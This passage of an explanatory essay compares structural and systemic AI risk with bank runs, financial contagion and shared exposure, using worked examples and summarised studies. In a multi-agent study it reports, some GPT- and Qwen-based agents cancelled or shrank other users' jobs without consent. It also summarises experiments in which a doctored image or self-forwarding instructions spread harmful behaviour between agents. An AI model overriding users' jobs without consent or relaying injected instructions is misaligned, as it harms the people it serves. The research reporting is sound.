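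Hacker and colleagues present irreversibility, one of their criteria, as a feature of existing definitions, but none of the seven definitions in their appendix mentions it. They set no threshold for any criterion and do not make clear what to do when a risk meets only some of them. When they applied the criteria to large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, all three qualified as systemic. The criteria do exclude isolated incidents, such as ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This gravely wronged one person, but it is not a systemic risk so long as such cases remain exceptional. The paper gives no example of a widespread harm that the criteria exclude. The criteria also omit incentives, so a race between developers would count only if the damage it caused met them.

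A serious argument for leaving a legal term broad is that legislators cannot list harms that nobody has yet seen. The history of the AI Act supports this. The first draft, from 2021, regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, appeared almost two years later, and legislators had to work out how to cover it during negotiations. Carey takes this as a sign that rigid risk categories can hamper lawmakers, but does not suggest leaving general-purpose AI unregulated. The EU's 2010 definition of systemic risk in finance is hardly more precise than the later definitions in its digital laws, and supervisors have been able to work with it.

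Financial authorities do, however, have fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators to go with the broad term "systemic risk", according to an earlier article by Palumbo that Hacker and colleagues cite. Methods for assessing systemic risk under the Digital Services Act are still missing, as noted above.

The defence also suits the AI Act less well than the Digital Services Act. Article 3(65) covers a broad range of harms, since "society as a whole" excludes very little, but a narrow range of models. If a small or outdated model used by thousands of hospitals caused a new kind of harm, the definition would probably miss it, although a flexible term should cover such surprises.

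Hacker and colleagues sensibly suggest separating the definition of systemic risk from the rules about who must act on it. Legislators would recognise in the law that any model can pose a systemic risk. They would then state openly that they are imposing special duties on only some developers, such as those whose models exceed a computing or capability threshold, to spare small firms or focus enforcement where it matters most. This would remove the puzzle over "specific" and keep the law open to unfamiliar harms. But it would not settle which system the law protects, and until that is settled, regulators will still struggle to say when a risk has become systemic.

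The table applies the four questions to the main texts, with the EU's financial definition and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay for comparison. Where a text leaves a point open, the entry gives the most natural reading.

| Text and its term | Which system? | From the system or to it? | Must the harm spread? | Are incentives the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial regulation of 2010: systemic | The financial system | To it | No, a serious disruption is enough | Not part of the definition |
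| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: structural | The environment in which people, companies and states decide | From it | No | Yes |
| Maham and Küspert: systemic | Society and the economy | To them, from concentrated development and fast adoption | No | Partly, but competition appears mainly under accidents |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 and 2026: systemic | Society, loosely | To it, from widespread use of AI | No | Not required |
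| Uuk and colleagues: systemic | Whole societies or economies | To them | In the definition, yes; in many of the 13 categories, no | Sometimes, as one source of risk |
| Digital Services Act: systemic | Unclear: platforms, or elections and public debate | Both | Wide spread among users is central | No |
| AI Act, Article 3(65): systemic | The EU market and society as a whole | To them, from the most advanced models | It must be able to, through products built on the model | No |
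| Code of Practice: systemic | As in the AI Act | As in the AI Act | As in the AI Act | No |
| Kilian: structural | Society and technology together | Both | Often, through feedback and cascades | Often, but not always |
| Hacker and colleagues: systemic | AI, platforms and the institutions that use them | Both | Yes, or it must be able to | Not a criterion |

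## Deciding whether a given AI risk is structural, systemic or both

Whatever a law or report calls an AI risk, one test can show whether it is structural and another whether it is systemic.

A risk is structural if it would stay about the same even if one of the actors involved, such as a company, a government or a user, acted with more care or less malice. In this test, everyone else's incentives stay the same, but they can respond to the change, which is easy to forget. For example, if a company holds back a risky product and a rival sells something similar to the same customers a month later, the company's restraint has delayed the harm by only a month.

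In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) draws a comparison with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep walking and that person hurries to catch up. Critch adds that it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to stay behind.

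A risk counts as systemic if one failure makes others more likely (contagion) or if one shock would hit many people or organisations at once (correlated exposure). *Systemic Risk: A Survey*, a European Central Bank working paper by De Bandt and Hartmann, also treats either as sufficient.

A risk can pass both tests, either one alone, or neither:

| | Systemic | Not systemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | A bank run | Loss of privacy as companies compete to collect personal data |
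| **Not structural** | A faulty update from one supplier with many customers | A crash due to one self-driving car's badly fitted camera |

The privacy example comes from *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the forum post by Clarke and Whittlestone. A company that collects less data may lose sales to rivals that collect more, and its former customers then hand their data to the rivals. The risk is structural but not systemic, because one person's loss of privacy does not usually cause another's. If all the companies stored their data with the same provider, a single break-in could expose everyone's data, and the risk would be systemic too.

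A faulty update is the reverse case, a risk that is systemic but not structural. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools available to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), warns that one bad update to widely used agents could cause failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was a similar failure, in which a security company's update crashed computers around the world. The risk is not structural because one supplier could prevent such a failure by testing better. It would become structural if customers left any supplier that took the time to test properly.

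The car crash is neither a structural nor a systemic risk, but only because the fault is limited to one car. A mistake in software used by a whole fleet would be a systemic risk, and commercial pressure to cut corners, as in the Uber crash, would add a structural one.

### Why a bank run passes both tests

Banks let depositors withdraw their money at any time, but lend most of it out for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models this arrangement mathematically. In the model, people do not know in advance when they will need their money. A bank gives those who need it early more than they could get by selling investments in a hurry, and funds this by reducing the returns to those who can wait. This promise is useful to depositors but makes the bank vulnerable to runs.

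Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, each of whom may withdraw 1 today. If the bank sells all its assets today, it raises only 80. If it keeps them until they mature, it receives 150, or 1.5 per depositor. The bank pays people in the order they arrive until it runs out of money. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody needs cash today.

If everyone else waits, a depositor gets 1 by withdrawing and 1.5 by waiting, so it is better to wait. If everyone else runs, the bank sells everything and can pay only the first 80 people. A depositor who joins the queue at a random place then has an 80 percent chance of getting 1, while one who waits gets nothing, so it is better to run. "All wait" and "all run" are therefore both stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, because no depositor can gain by being the only one to act differently.

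A tipping point lies between these extremes. To pay out 1 today, the bank must sell assets that would have been worth 1.875 at maturity, so each withdrawal leaves less for those who wait.

| Other depositors who withdraw | Payment for waiting | Payment for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 57 | Just over 1 | 1 |
| 58 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.80 on average |

A depositor should run only if they expect at least 58 others to withdraw, so whether a run happens depends on what depositors expect of each other. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a bad earnings report or a run at another bank could start a run, and so could sunspots, if enough people believed that others would react to them.

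The run passes the structural test because one patient depositor cannot stop it. The other 99 still claim more than the 80 the bank can raise, so the bank fails anyway and the patient depositor loses everything. One person's choice could make a difference only if total withdrawals were close to what the bank can raise.

A bank run passes the systemic test because each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw, and because a run at one bank can frighten the customers of the next. Diamond and Dybvig's model has only one bank, representing the whole industry, so it does not show how runs spread between banks. Schwarcz notes that about 2,000 US banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933.

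Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of nuclear deterrence has a similar form. Both governments might prefer to hold fire if each trusted the other to do the same, but once that trust failed, one government's restraint would not remove the other's fear.

### How deposit insurance removes the run

The bank in the example could prevent runs by promising only 0.8 for an early withdrawal. Each payment would then use up exactly one depositor's share of the assets, and a depositor who waited would get 1.5 whatever the others did. But customers could do just as well by holding the assets themselves, so the bank would no longer provide a useful service.

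The bank could also stop payments after a fixed number of withdrawals. If it stopped after 40, everyone still waiting would eventually receive 1.25, and nobody who could wait would have a reason to run. This works well when the bank knows how many people need cash right away, but if it guesses too low, some of them cannot get their money.

Deposit insurance avoids that problem. Suppose the government guarantees every depositor at least 1. A depositor who waits then gets 1 even if everyone else runs, and as much as 1.5 if they don't. A depositor who runs gets 1, so running is never better than waiting.

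Diamond and Dybvig's version rules out the run with a tax, which the government can charge after it has seen how many people withdrew. In the example, a tax of 20 percent in a run would leave each person who withdrew with 0.8. The government would put the proceeds back into the bank, which could then keep enough assets to pay 1.5 to anyone who waited. Waiting is now better whatever the others do, so "all run" is no longer stable. Since nobody runs, the government never has to collect the tax.

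The number of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after the model appeared. According to a Cato Institute critique, the model almost certainly contributed to this increase.

Deposit insurance creates a moral hazard that the model leaves out. The model's banks hold only safe assets, but real bankers choose how much risk to take, and insured depositors have little reason to watch them. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged this problem and expected that insurance would need regulation alongside it. Schwarcz cites losses of $150 billion at American savings and loan associations that deposit insurance had allowed to keep operating after they became insolvent.

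History also suggests that the model explains the failure of weak banks better than that of strong ones. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. It found that runs on failing banks were common before deposit insurance, but that the banks that failed after runs usually had serious losses already. *Bank Failures* (2026), a later review by the same economists, found that runs rarely destroyed strong banks, which typically survived with help from other banks, new capital, public signals of strength or a suspension of withdrawals.

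According to *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides on this research, the median failing bank lost 14 percent of its deposits before closing in the years without federal deposit insurance, and about 2 percent once insurance was introduced. Insurance therefore seems to have largely ended runs, as Diamond and Dybvig predicted. But banks continued to fail because of bad loans, which insurance could not fix.

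### Why firms do not pay for the harm they pass on

Everyone in a bank run would be better off if nobody rushed to withdraw. Schwarcz compares systemic risk to an overgrazed common pasture, a harder problem known as the tragedy of the commons. A firm keeps the profit from a risky investment, but if the firm fails, part of the loss falls on other firms and on people outside finance. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others.

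Suppose a bank can earn 10 from a trade but expects the trade to cost it 4 and everyone else 12. It makes the trade because it comes out 6 ahead, although society as a whole is 6 worse off. If it declines, it gives up the 6 and remains exposed to similar trades by other banks.

Schwarcz doubts that firms would solve the problem even if they could act together. A financial collapse causes poverty and unemployment far beyond the firms, so an agreement that served all of them would still require too little caution. Firms also tend to discount disasters because they are rare. The managers of Long-Term Capital Management knew that irrational markets could ruin the fund, but trusted the models that had made it money.

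*Perspectives on Regulating Systemic Risk*, a later restatement of Schwarcz's argument, adds a legal reason. Companies have an incentive to take any risk with a positive expected value for their shareholders unless the law forbids the harm to others or makes the company pay for it. For the largest financial firms, no other law prohibits systemic harm, and the victims cannot recover their losses through lawsuits.

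A commons problem and a run need different remedies. In a run, each depositor would rather wait if the others will, so a believable guarantee may be enough, and it may never cost anything. In the trade example, the bank gains by taking the risk whatever other banks do, so reassurance about their behaviour would not change its decision. Someone has to change the payoff, for instance with a tax or a limit, and keep that measure in place.

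*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, makes a similar argument about AI. The experts tended to name different groups as most vulnerable to the risks and most responsible for addressing them. The study argues that much of the harm falls on users and the wider community, while competition discourages the responsible companies from taking precautions. These findings are based on expert opinion rather than measurements of who bears the harm.

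The commons argument also applies to some AI risks more than others. A company may lose customers if its chatbot often gives them wrong answers, so it has a reason to fix the chatbot. The company has less reason to prevent harm to people who never bought the product and will never know which company was responsible.

### Groups with one AI agent or many

Simulations can show when self-interest ruins a shared resource. In one game in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), software agents harvest apples. The agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit, but the slower regrowth hurts all of them. A single agent achieved the best result, while groups could strip the trees until nothing grew back. In another game, where harvesting mushrooms makes more appear, the total reward rose with the number of agents. Whether adding agents does harm therefore depends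 on the resource and on who suffers when it is used.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, examined a more realistic version of the problem, in which people who share something each send their own AI agent to act for them. They wrote 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- researchers with an overnight budget for AI use that is too small for all their jobs
- programmers who each want a correction added to shared software before a deadline
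- urgent patients who contact a fully booked clinic
- groups that order food or book travel together

In each scenario, the experiments compared a coordinator, one agent serving everyone, with teams in which each person had a separate agent. Agents could message each other in some teams but not in "silent" ones. Nobody gave the agents a common goal. The experiments used up to five models, depending on the setting, and normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

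The coordinator did better in all four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the models:

| Setting | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Shared software | Value of corrections added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
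| Group orders and bookings | One person's explicit request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

Without messages, the same model's teams reached only 7 percent of the best possible result in the budget setting. In the clinic, however, agents in teams without messages could still read shared notes about the patients, and these teams generally did as well as teams with messages or better.

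Conflict between users explains only part of the gap. In the budget setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a group can score well even when some of its members are treated poorly.

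In at least 94 percent of team runs on the group bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed the order. But the agent often completed the order before the message reached it, so the request was in the material it was working from only 47 to 67 percent of the time.

The coordinator also had more information, since it received everyone's requests directly. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of having agents serve different people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) notes that gaps in information can cause coordination to fail even among agents with the same goal.

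The most direct structural test would have been to replace one agent with a better one, which Paliskara and colleagues did not do. Their attempts to repair the teams still offer some evidence. When they reran failed group bookings with a rule that an agent must read its messages before completing an order, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent when nothing changed. Making one agent more attentive might have prevented many of these failures, so they look more like ordinary accidents.

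The budget setting looks more structural. The researchers added a lead agent there to direct the others. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not. This fits their explanation that no agent had taken responsibility for setting priorities. A single agent could not have set priorities for the whole group by using less of the budget.

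The experiment provides less evidence about systemic risk. One agent's use of a shared budget or calendar leaves less for the others, but Paliskara and colleagues measured how well the groups did, not whether one failure set off another. Real workplaces may also have nobody with the authority to appoint a lead.

### When malice, incompetence and incentives mix

A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post objected to the description of the Uber crash as an accident. One of the two writers conceded the point, replying that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often "a complicated mixture of all three". The writer also doubted that labelling risks by what "mostly" caused them was clear or useful.

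A risk can pass the structural test and still involve malice or incompetence, so this objection counts against schemes that put every harm in exactly one category, but not against the two tests. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of researchers who publish a language model to improve their reputations or satisfy a journal, after which someone uses it to mass-produce false stories. That person acts with malice, while the researchers respond to incentives. Prosecuting that person may be justified, but if a hundred others can do the same, most of the risk remains, and changing the publishing rules may do more good.

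Explanations of an AI risk can focus on individual actors or on the process around them. Critch compares the two to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body in different ways. The remedy that follows from the first kind of explanation is to design every AI system to care strongly about human survival, and the remedy from the second is to reduce the competitive pressure that leads companies to hand over control. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

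Other researchers also prefer to describe a risk in several ways rather than put it in a single category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional and whether it involves one agent or many. It warns that real risks can combine, as when an AI race between countries leads to a cyberattack on autonomous weapons.

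The objection is still partly right, because saying that a risk stays "about the same" after one actor improves is no more precise than saying that its causes are "mostly" structural. An analyst can be more precise by naming the actor and estimating how much of the risk would remain if that actor behaved better. If better behaviour by the largest developer would remove 60 percent of a risk, a rule for that developer is an obvious place to start, but if it would remove only 2 percent, the rule will have to cover its competitors too.

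The labels can also affect whom people blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah wrote that "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. David Krueger, who wrote the post, worried that avoiding the word would lead people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less cautious.

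The structural test does not determine who deserves blame. A company that skips a safety check may deserve a fine even if every competitor would have skipped it too. Fining that company alone would do little to reduce the risk, but if all the companies expected a fine for skipping the check, that could make it worth doing.

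## Tracing contagion: how one failure causes others

Two bank failures in the same week are a case of contagion only if one bank would have survived had the other not failed. To find out, an analyst has to trace how losses spread from one to the other. This method comes from models of banking, and much of it also works for AI systems, although one of the best-known results about banks often does not apply to them.

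### Three routes between banks

Unpaid debts are the most direct route. A lender survives a borrower's default only if its capital is larger than the loss.

Forced sales can carry losses between banks that have never dealt with each other. A failing bank sells its assets in a hurry, their price drops, and every bank that holds similar assets has to record a loss. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) simulated this by letting the price fall 10 percent once banks had sold a tenth of all such assets. They thought their model probably understated the effect, because only failed banks sold assets in it, while real prices tend to fall before anyone defaults.

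Failure can also spread through a loss of confidence, as when a run at one bank frightens customers of another. Allen and Gale (2000), in *Financial Contagion*, acknowledge this route but leave it out of their model to focus on the claims banks hold on one another.

### A worked example with four banks

Suppose that banks A, B, C and D each have capital of 5, and that each has borrowed a total of 9 from the others. A then fails because of fraud. For simplicity, we assume that a failed bank repays nothing to other banks.

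The outcome depends on who lent to whom. If the loans form a ring, A owes 9 to B, B owes 9 to C, C owes 9 to D, and D owes 9 to A. When A fails, B loses 9, which is more than its capital, and fails. C then loses 9 and fails, and so does D. If each bank has instead borrowed 3 from each of the others, B, C and D lose only 3 each when A fails, and all three survive with capital of 2.

If the debts double, so that each bank owes 18, the ring still collapses, and spreading the debts evenly no longer helps. B, C and D lose 6 each and all fail at once. The safest arrangement now separates the banks into groups. If A and B lend only to each other, and C and D do the same, A's failure ruins B but does not affect C or D.

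| Who lends to whom | Failures if each bank owes 9 | Failures if each bank owes 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | All four | All four |
| Even spreading | A only | All four |
| Two separate pairs | A and B | A and B |

If A owes less than 15, the combined capital of B, C and D, each of them can absorb an equal share of the loss. If A owes more, no division of the loss could save all three, and an equal division ruins every one. When A owes 18, fewer banks fail if they are linked in separate pairs, because B's capital absorbs 5 of the loss and the creditors of the two failed banks, such as their depositors, bear the other 13.

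The routes can also combine. In the example with debts of 9, spread evenly, B, C and D each have 2 left after the loss on A's debts. If each also holds bonds worth 50, and A's hurried sale of similar bonds lowers their price by 5 percent, each loses another 2.5, which is more than it has left. Each bank could have survived either loss alone. A rule that limited lending between banks would have reduced the loss on A's debts but not stopped the fall in bond prices.

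### What the network models add

Allen and Gale's model also has four parts, called regions. Customers in two of the regions usually need more cash than those in the other two, so banks keep deposits with each other as a kind of insurance. The arrangement works until region A needs slightly more cash than expected and the whole system runs short.

Banks' deposits with one another redistribute cash without adding to the total. Every bank would rather withdraw those deposits than sell its long-term investments at a loss, so they all withdraw at once and the withdrawals cancel out. Region A gets no help and goes bankrupt. In a ring, the loss then grows as it passes from region to region, because each bankrupt region has also sold investments cheaply. Allen and Gale show that the same shock can bankrupt all four regions in a ring but only A in a fully connected system, where every region has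 claims on every other. Each region's deposit in A is half as large in the fully connected system as in the ring, although its total deposits in other regions are larger. If the regions are linked only in two separate pairs, the crisis cannot spread beyond A and its partner.

This result explains how links can make a system safer, but Allen and Gale assumed that nobody had expected the shock, so their banks had not prepared for it. They also point out that banks free to lend to everyone may still choose a lending pattern that spreads a crisis.

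Gai and Kapadia modeled 1,000 banks instead of four, with random links between them. Each bank had capital equal to 4 percent of its assets and had lent 20 percent of its assets to other banks, in equal amounts. If one borrower defaulted, a bank with four borrowers would lose 5 percent of its assets, more than its capital, and fail, while a bank with ten borrowers would lose only 2 percent and survive.

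They made one randomly chosen bank fail, counted how many others failed as a result, and repeated this 1,000 times for each average number of links. They counted a run as contagion if more than 5 percent of the system failed. When banks had three or four links on average, contagion occurred in about 80 percent of runs. When they had more than eight, it occurred in at most five runs out of 1,000, but in each of those runs every bank failed.

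More links between banks made the first round of failures less likely, because each bank lent less to any one borrower. But if several banks did fail, a well-connected survivor had probably lent to more than one of them, so a bank with ten borrowers that could withstand one default could still be brought down by three.

Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile". It can come through many shocks unharmed and then collapse after one that looks no different but happens to hit a weak point. In the 2010 version of their paper, they argued that nobody should have relied on the financial system's record of withstanding fairly large shocks in the years before 2007. A recession that reduces every bank's capital can also make contagion possible where it was not before.

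Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved where the benefit of links turns into a danger. In their model, each of *n* banks normally earns *a* and owes *v* to outsiders such as depositors, who must be paid first. The spare cash in the whole system is therefore *n*(*a* − *v*). They compared networks in which every bank has the same total debts and those debts are large enough for contagion to occur:

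- If one bank suffers a loss smaller than the system's spare cash, even spreading is the safest arrangement and a ring is the most fragile.
- If the loss is larger, even spreading becomes as fragile as the ring, and groups of banks with only weak ties to each other do better.

If several banks suffer equal losses at once, the critical size of each loss is the spare cash divided by the number of banks hit. A system that could absorb one large loss may therefore not survive three of the same size. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that increasing all the debts by the same factor makes any of these networks more fragile, as doubling them did in the four-bank example.

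Their model also gives a way to find the bank whose failure would do the most damage. It uses harmonic distance, the average number of moves needed to reach the failed bank from another bank. Each move goes from a bank to one that owes it money, with larger debts more likely to be chosen. After a large shock, every bank within a certain distance of the failed one also fails. In the four-bank ring, B is 1 move from A, C is 2 and D is 3. When debts are spread evenly, all three have a distance of 3. When the banks form separate pairs, C and D can never reach A, so their distance is infinite and they are safe. Counting only A's direct lenders would miss the danger to C and D in the ring.

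These findings all come from models. According to Gai and Kapadia, studies that traced failures through actual or estimated loans between banks found relatively little scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. These results are consistent with Kaufman and Scott's finding that shared exposures had done more damage than chains of unpaid debt. But if contagion is rare and severe, as the simulations suggest, a few decades without it are weak evidence that it cannot happen.

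### Applying the method to AI

To trace contagion among AI systems, an analyst can list the nodes (the systems, companies and people that might fail), the links between them, what passes along each link, and what could absorb it. This is how the list might look for a supply chain, in which companies build products on someone else's model, and for a group of agents that deal with each other:

| | Model supply chain | Interacting agents |
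|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Developers, cloud companies, businesses that build products, customers | Agents, the people they act for, shared tools and files |
| Links | Access to a model, updates, output that others reuse as data | Messages, delegated tasks, prices in a shared market |
| What passes along them | Outages, faulty changes, false or biased text | Mistakes, distorted goals, malicious instructions |
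| What could absorb it | Tests before an update, an older version to fall back on, a second supplier | Filters, limits on what an agent may do, human approval, pauses |

Suppose a developer updates a model, and a tool that uses it to summarise medical records starts leaving out some doses. A hospital's ordering agent relies on the summaries and orders too little of a drug, and the pharmacy runs out. The error has crossed three links. A test by the toolmaker, a rule that flags unusual orders or a pharmacist's check could have stopped it.

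The lesson about spreading debts evenly applies where what passes along a link can be divided, as computing work can. In a computing version of the four-bank example, four data centres run the same AI service, each with spare capacity of 5. If one fails while handling a load of 9, the others can take 3 each. If it fails while handling 18, they have to take 6 each, and all three overload.

False information and malicious instructions do not divide in this way. When an agent sends a bad instruction to three others, each receives the whole instruction. Gai and Kapadia drew the same contrast between banks and epidemics. In most models of disease, an extra contact only gives an infection another way to spread, while an extra borrower also lets a bank divide its risks. For many AI links, the disease model is the better guide, and adding connections makes the system more dangerous even when the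 original fault is small.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 survey led by Lewis Hammond, describes several experiments in which harm spread like this. In one by Gu and colleagues, a single doctored image could set off harmful behaviour that passed from agent to agent in a simulated network of up to a million. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For instance, if the number of infected agents doubled at every step, it would take about 10 steps to reach a thousand agents and about 20 to reach a million. Lee and Tiwari got a similar effect using text instructions that made each compromised agent forward them to others. Ju and colleagues altered one agent's internal parameters so that it treated a falsehood as knowledge. The falsehood then spread through group chats and persisted when agents stored it and looked it up later.

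These experiments show that this route can work, but not how often it would work against agents that filter their messages or run on different models. The attackers were also looking for a weakness.

Errors can also build up without an attacker. In a small experiment, Hammond's team had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, the model tried to answer ten factual questions about the original. Its score fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6 percent per step, which a check of any single rewrite might not catch. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the rate is weak evidence about current models. Some of the loss may be harmless, since a humorous version can leave out a fact without getting it wrong.

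Chains of delegation have a similar weakness. Each agent that hands on part of a task passes on goals as well as facts, so the last agent may be working towards something the user never asked for. More broadly, the survey argues that a system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm in a network. A developer who tests only the model has not tested how it interacts with other systems.

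Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms reacted to price movements that other algorithms had helped to cause. Later research concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not start it. Prices linked the algorithms, as in a forced sale, and a temporary halt in trading served as an absorber.

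### When AI calms a financial crisis and when it speeds one up

Modern AI can handle a much wider range of financial decisions than those algorithms could. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) examines how this might affect a crisis, using a game in which investors must decide whether to run or stay. Staying costs *c*, and pays *b* if there is no crisis. Running costs nothing and pays nothing. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ, a measure of the system's resilience that each investor can only estimate.

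An investor who is indifferent between running and staying treats every share of others running, from none to all, as equally likely. The system then survives with probability θ, so staying is worth *b*θ − *c* on average, which is zero when θ equals *c*/*b*. Below that threshold investors run and a crisis follows, and above it they stay. If staying costs 1 and pays 2 if the system survives, the threshold is 0.5, so only systems that could withstand the exit of half their investors avoid a crisis.

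Danielsson and Uthemann then look at three ways in which AI might change the game.

Better information makes investors act more alike, though it does not move the threshold. AI can calm a small disturbance this way, because fewer investors run from a sound system by mistake. But nearly all of them run when the system is weak.

AI systems often learn from the same data and use similar designs, which makes shared information dangerous. If they all rely heavily on the same public signal, it can coordinate them, and a run may start simply because each system expects the others to run.

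Speed raises the threshold. Suppose that a human who tries to get out succeeds only with probability *p*, while an AI always succeeds, and that AI makes up a share μ of investors. The threshold becomes

θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

With *c*/*b* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 if all the investors are human, 0.4 if half are AI, and 0.5 if all are AI. A system that could withstand the exit of 35 percent of its investors would be safe in the all-human market but suffer a crisis in the half-AI one.

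The formula also gives that last figure for humans who can always get out in time. The extra danger therefore comes from removing a delay that used to hold back part of the run, and a fast enough banking app could remove that delay without any AI. The model also assumes that every AI can get out, no matter how many try, whereas in a real run sellers need buyers and a bank can pay only until its cash runs out.

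Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably reduce everyday ups and downs in markets while making extreme events worse. They derive this from theory and do not test it on market data. But their conclusion resembles Gai and Kapadia's result, and it gives supervisors the same reason for caution, since they might take a long calm period after banks adopt AI as proof that the technology is safe.

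One proposal is for central banks to commit in advance to lending automatically once prices fall by a set amount. AI systems that took this commitment into account would have no reason to adopt strategies that pay off only when prices fall further. Like deposit insurance, the commitment could prevent the run it was meant to address. It could also encourage investors to take more risk, the moral hazard that worried the Lamfalussy committee in 1990.

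### Where the comparison with banks weakens

When one bank lends to another, it records the loan as a sum of money, so a supervisor can compare the possible loss with the lender's capital. Most links between AI systems have no such record. A company may know which model it pays for, but not which models its suppliers use or which outside agents its own agents have contacted. Even with a complete list of those contacts, a supervisor could not tell how much harm each could transmit, because outages, false statements and malicious instructions have no common unit of measurement.

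Financial records have gaps too. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) notes that most data stays inside the firms that produce it, and that authorities often cannot share what they collect. In the 2008 crisis, nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, the complex securities that banks had made from loans. Reporting rules have since improved matters, and financial authorities can demand almost all the data later if they need it, but the equivalent records for AI may not exist.

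The lack of prices also matters. A bank that lends to a shaky borrower can charge more interest or lend less, so it has some reason to limit a dangerous link. An agent that accepts a message from a stranger usually pays nothing for the risk. Even in banking, prices solve only part of the problem. In a working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors but ignore the effect on everyone further along the chain.

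The models also rely on features of debt that AI links may lack. A bank with enough money pays its creditors in full, so its losses do not affect them unless it defaults. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that this is why the pattern of links matters so much. In their related work on networks where effects pass on in simple proportion, a ring was as stable as any other arrangement in which every member had equally strong links. An analyst therefore cannot tell which pattern of links is safe without knowing how a failure passes from one AI system to the next.

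Gai and Kapadia held the links between banks fixed during a crisis, reasonably assuming that banks would have no time to change them. Software agents can find new partners in seconds, so a regulator's map of their links could quickly go out of date. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also raises the possibility that agents will come to prefer dealing with other AI systems, because these are faster or cheaper than people, and that a few systems will become far more central than anyone intended.

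Danielsson and Uthemann want an official registry in which financial firms list all the AI systems they use for critical functions. Supervisors would then know many of the nodes in the network, but to trace contagion they would also need to know what each system depends on, which other systems can send it instructions, and who or what can cut these connections.

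## Checking for correlated exposure: many users failing at once

Cutting the links between firms can stop contagion, but it doesn't help unconnected firms that depend on the same thing. Two hospitals that never deal with each other may misread the same kind of scan on the same morning because they bought the same software. Neither passed the fault to the other, so tracing their dealings wouldn't reveal the cause. An analyst has to look for what the hospitals have in common and estimate how often it could fail for both at once.

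### Ten firms and one model

Suppose ten firms screen payments for fraud, each with its own AI model. Each model misjudges 5 percent of cases, independently of the others. When a new kind of fraud appears, an average of 0.5 firms misjudge it (10 × 0.05). The chance that all ten do is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

All ten firms then adopt a better model that misjudges only 2 percent of cases. The average number of errors per case falls to 0.2. But every copy makes the same mistakes, so the chance that all ten firms misjudge the same case is now 2 percent.

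| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm errs | 5% | 2% |
| Average number of firms that err | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one firm errs | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that at least five firms err | About 1 in 16,000 | 2% |
| Chance that all ten firms err | About 1 in 10 trillion | 2% |

If each error does the same harm regardless of what happens at other firms, the switch cuts the harm by 60 percent. But simultaneous errors may do extra damage, for instance because customers of a firm in trouble have nowhere else to go. Suppose this extra damage occurs when five or more firms err together. The switch prevents 0.3 errors per case on average but adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of such a joint failure. It therefore does more harm than good if the extra damage from a joint failure is more than about 15 times the harm from a single error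 (0.3 / 0.02 = 15).

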